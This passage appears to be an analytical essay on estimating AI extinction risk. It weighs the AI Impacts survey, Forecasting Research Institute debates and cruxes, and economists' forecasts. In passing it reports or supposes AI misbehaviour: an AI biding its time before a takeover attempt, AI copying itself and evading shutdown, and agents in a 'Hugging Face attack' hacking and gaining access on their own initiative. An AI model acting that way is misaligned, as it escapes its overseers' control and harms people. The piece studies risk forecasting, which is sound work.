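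Another approach is the one insurers use for earthquakes, which is to estimate how often large ones happen from how often small ones do. Suppose AI incidents that cause at least $1 million of damage happen ten times a year, and incidents ten times as costly are always ten times as rare. Incidents costing at least $1 billion would then happen about once a century. Cowen could check a model like that every year. The risk writers would object that small incidents such as hacked servers reveal little about the chance of a takeover, because an AI that expects its attempt to fail has a reason to wait.

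### The survey behind the numbers

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts conducted the survey that Jones cited, questioning 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), in one version of their question they asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

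The survey's outcome is broader than the one in Jones's models, where everyone dies. A respondent could reasonably count a future in which AIs run the world and people live on without any say in it as permanent disempowerment. Hanson expects something close to such a future and doesn't regard it as a disaster. An economist who uses the survey's median as the chance that everyone dies will therefore overstate what the researchers believe, though it's impossible to tell from the answers by how much.

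AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%. The mean had risen by only about an eighth, to 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 49% of them say 10% or more in one year and 51% do in the next, the median can jump from 5% to 10% although hardly anyone has changed their mind.

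The best argument for trusting the survey is that it reaches well beyond people who work on AI risk. AI Impacts invited everyone it could find who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave them at least 25%. They know how the systems work and have some professional interest in believing their field is harmless.

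But only about a tenth of them replied. The 51% comes to about 760 people, or just under 4% of the 19,874 addresses that AI Impacts wrote to. If everyone else would have said 1%, the true median would be 1%. People who worry about extinction may well be more willing to answer questions about it. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered nearly the same question and gave a mean of 50.5%.

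Other people missing from the survey could push the figure up. The survey team thinks it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) drew on interviews with 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than people at those companies. Some insiders give high figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in a video interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*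 notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative.

The wording of a question also changes the answers. The 2024 respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation could be automated, and the answer was 2098. The two outcomes are nearly the same, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the chance that the surveys attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

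Knowing how to build AI is also a different skill from forecasting what it will do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the predictions of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on questions about the next year or two. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The superforecasters' record doesn't show that they are right about 2100. They expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

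The survey's figures now turn up in sources that look independent of it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and warns that their answers probably echo polls of experts in their training data. Acemoglu and Lensman's 20% and Smith's 10% also rest partly on such polls. Similar figures in several places may therefore reflect the opinions of the same few thousand researchers.

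The 2024 answers also came before the agents that changed Smith's mind and the attack that changed Gans's. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, while almost half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The sample is small, and the answers can't be compared with a probability of extinction.

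### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI risk because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. If so, a long and careful debate should bring them closer. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* the next year. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, mostly AI safety researchers. They chose the sceptics for their low estimates and well-argued forecasts, not as economists, but many reasoned much as Hanson does.

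The participants read background material, wrote to each other on a forum and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
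| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The estimates moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

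Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants for cruxes. The two groups and the organisers suggested about 250, and the participants made forecasts on the best of them. They estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. From those answers, the organisers calculated how high each person would have to put the risk if it didn't.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. In a typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2% and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9%. The calculation for this pair shows that the crux does little to narrow the 22.7-point gap between them.

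- If testers find these abilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, and the gap grows to about 30 points.
- If they don't, Blake stays at about 0.2% and Yael falls to 19.4%, and the gap shrinks to about 19 points.
- Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that testers find them.

The average gap afterwards is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give a reduction of 1.2 points, or about 5% of the gap, apparently because they use a logarithmic measure. By either calculation, the best question that 22 people could find in two months leaves about 95% of the disagreement. It also narrows the gap between the pair only if nothing alarming happens.

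### What would change each group's mind

The same forecasts show what each group treats as evidence. The table gives median estimates of the risk by 2100 after each answer.

| By 2030, will this happen? | Chance, according to the worried / the sceptics | Worried group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
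| AI changes the result of a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 21% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
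| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The sceptics respond to demonstrations, while the worried group responds to theory and to the people who produce it. A theoretical solution to alignment would divide the worried group's odds of catastrophe by about 15 and leave the median sceptic's unchanged. A finding of dangerous abilities would multiply the sceptics' odds by ten but raise the worried group's by only about an eighth, partly because they half expect it and partly because some of them would be glad that testers had caught it in time. Medians from 11 people are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

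The sides disagree partly because they have different standards of evidence and partly because they start from different probabilities. Suppose both agreed that some event was ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The median sceptic would rise from 0.1% to 1%, and someone at 25% would rise to 77%. Both would have used the evidence in the same way, but the gap between them would have grown from about 25 percentage points to about 76. To bring the sceptic to 25%, the event would have to be more than 300 times as likely in the world heading for catastrophe.

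Those starting points come from what each group regards as normal. Both agree that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics think the extraordinary claim is that a species which has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades. The worried group thinks it is that people will survive alongside something much smarter than they are. The sceptics list everything that would have to go wrong for people to die out, and if there are five such steps with a 50% chance each, the risk is about 3%. The worried group lists everything that would have to go right for people to survive, so the same arithmetic gives a 3% chance of survival and a 97% risk, but neither calculation is evidence for the choice of list.

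The last row of the table matters most for this debate. Cowen's half a point of extra growth and Acemoglu's 5% of tasks are forecasts about the economy, and the median person in either group would not change their estimate of the risk if growth were twice the usual rate. The most informative question for the worried group was whether world growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2070. They gave this a 43% chance, while the sceptics gave it 2%. But such growth would tend to increase the disagreement.

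People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. The worried participants mostly expected to learn little from new policies, yet three of them shifted their views because of policy within weeks. Their median risk estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes considering what two escalating AI disasters would mean, and 17% after about an hour on nearly the same question.

### Have events answered any of the questions?

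Most of the questions run until 2030, and several need a panel to judge them, so what follows is an unofficial interpretation of the criteria.

Mathematics is the clearest case in which AI can achieve something historic without supplying the kind of evidence that either side was waiting for. One question was whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture or any open problem on the Hilbert or Millennium Prize lists. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, so here the sceptics expected more of AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) discusses a large collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. According to Smith and Naam, AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, soon after that release. If a panel agrees that AI found the key steps, the answer to the question is yes. But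 the answer hardly affects either side's estimate of the risk. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the worried group's would be 20% instead of 24%.

One question about power-seeking is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after the system does something from a list that includes hacking on its own initiative. The Hugging Face attack fits that list, but it is less clear whether OpenAI's response counts as trying to disable a system or only as ending a test. The sceptics gave a yes a 5% chance and said it would put the risk at 0.2%. The worried group gave it a 30% chance, and a yes would raise their estimate of the risk from 18% to 30%.

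The attack does not settle the best crux. The agents gained access that might be useful, but the published accounts do not show them copying themselves or evading a serious attempt to switch them off. The question may be hard to settle at all. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong could not tell whether a program would count as evading shutdown if it restarted its own copies, or only if it broke into secure computing clusters, which is far harder.

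The answer to the question about alignment researchers will probably be no. Paul Christiano, one of the five, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). If neither halves his estimate, a yes would require all three of the others to halve theirs. One of those three is Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. A no would raise the worried group's median to 32% and leave the sceptics' unchanged.

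Gans's response to the attack shows that someone who holds the sceptics' standard of evidence can still change position quickly. This is some evidence against the charge that people who ask for demonstrations will always ask for another.

### What surveys of economists measure

Gans, Jones and Smith each described a change of mind, but three cases don't show what economists in general think. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that comes closer to doing so. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the researchers surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy research, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

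The median respondent in every group expected AI to become much more capable by 2030. Every group also expected the economy to grow 2.5% a year, the same figure Cowen gave. Official and private forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. So economists who expect modest growth do not necessarily think AI will stall.

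Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a press article on the survey, which found most economists still saw little sign of AI disrupting the job market but were starting to take seriously the possibility that it soon could. That is a real shift, but it concerns jobs. The published summaries cover growth, employment and policy but give no probability of catastrophe, and a forecast of 2.5% growth doesn't imply one.

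The survey also closed five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Finding out whether economists as a group have become more worried would require asking the same people for the probability of the same outcome by the same date, before and after. None of the surveys described here does that. Signatures on public statements are a weaker guide, because signatories endorse a sentence without giving a probability, and economists who refused to sign can't be distinguished from those who were never asked. Adding the AI Impacts question to the next survey of economists would add little to its cost. Until someone does, the evidence comes mostly from economists who chose to write about the subject, and those who have changed their minds have more reason to write than those who haven't.
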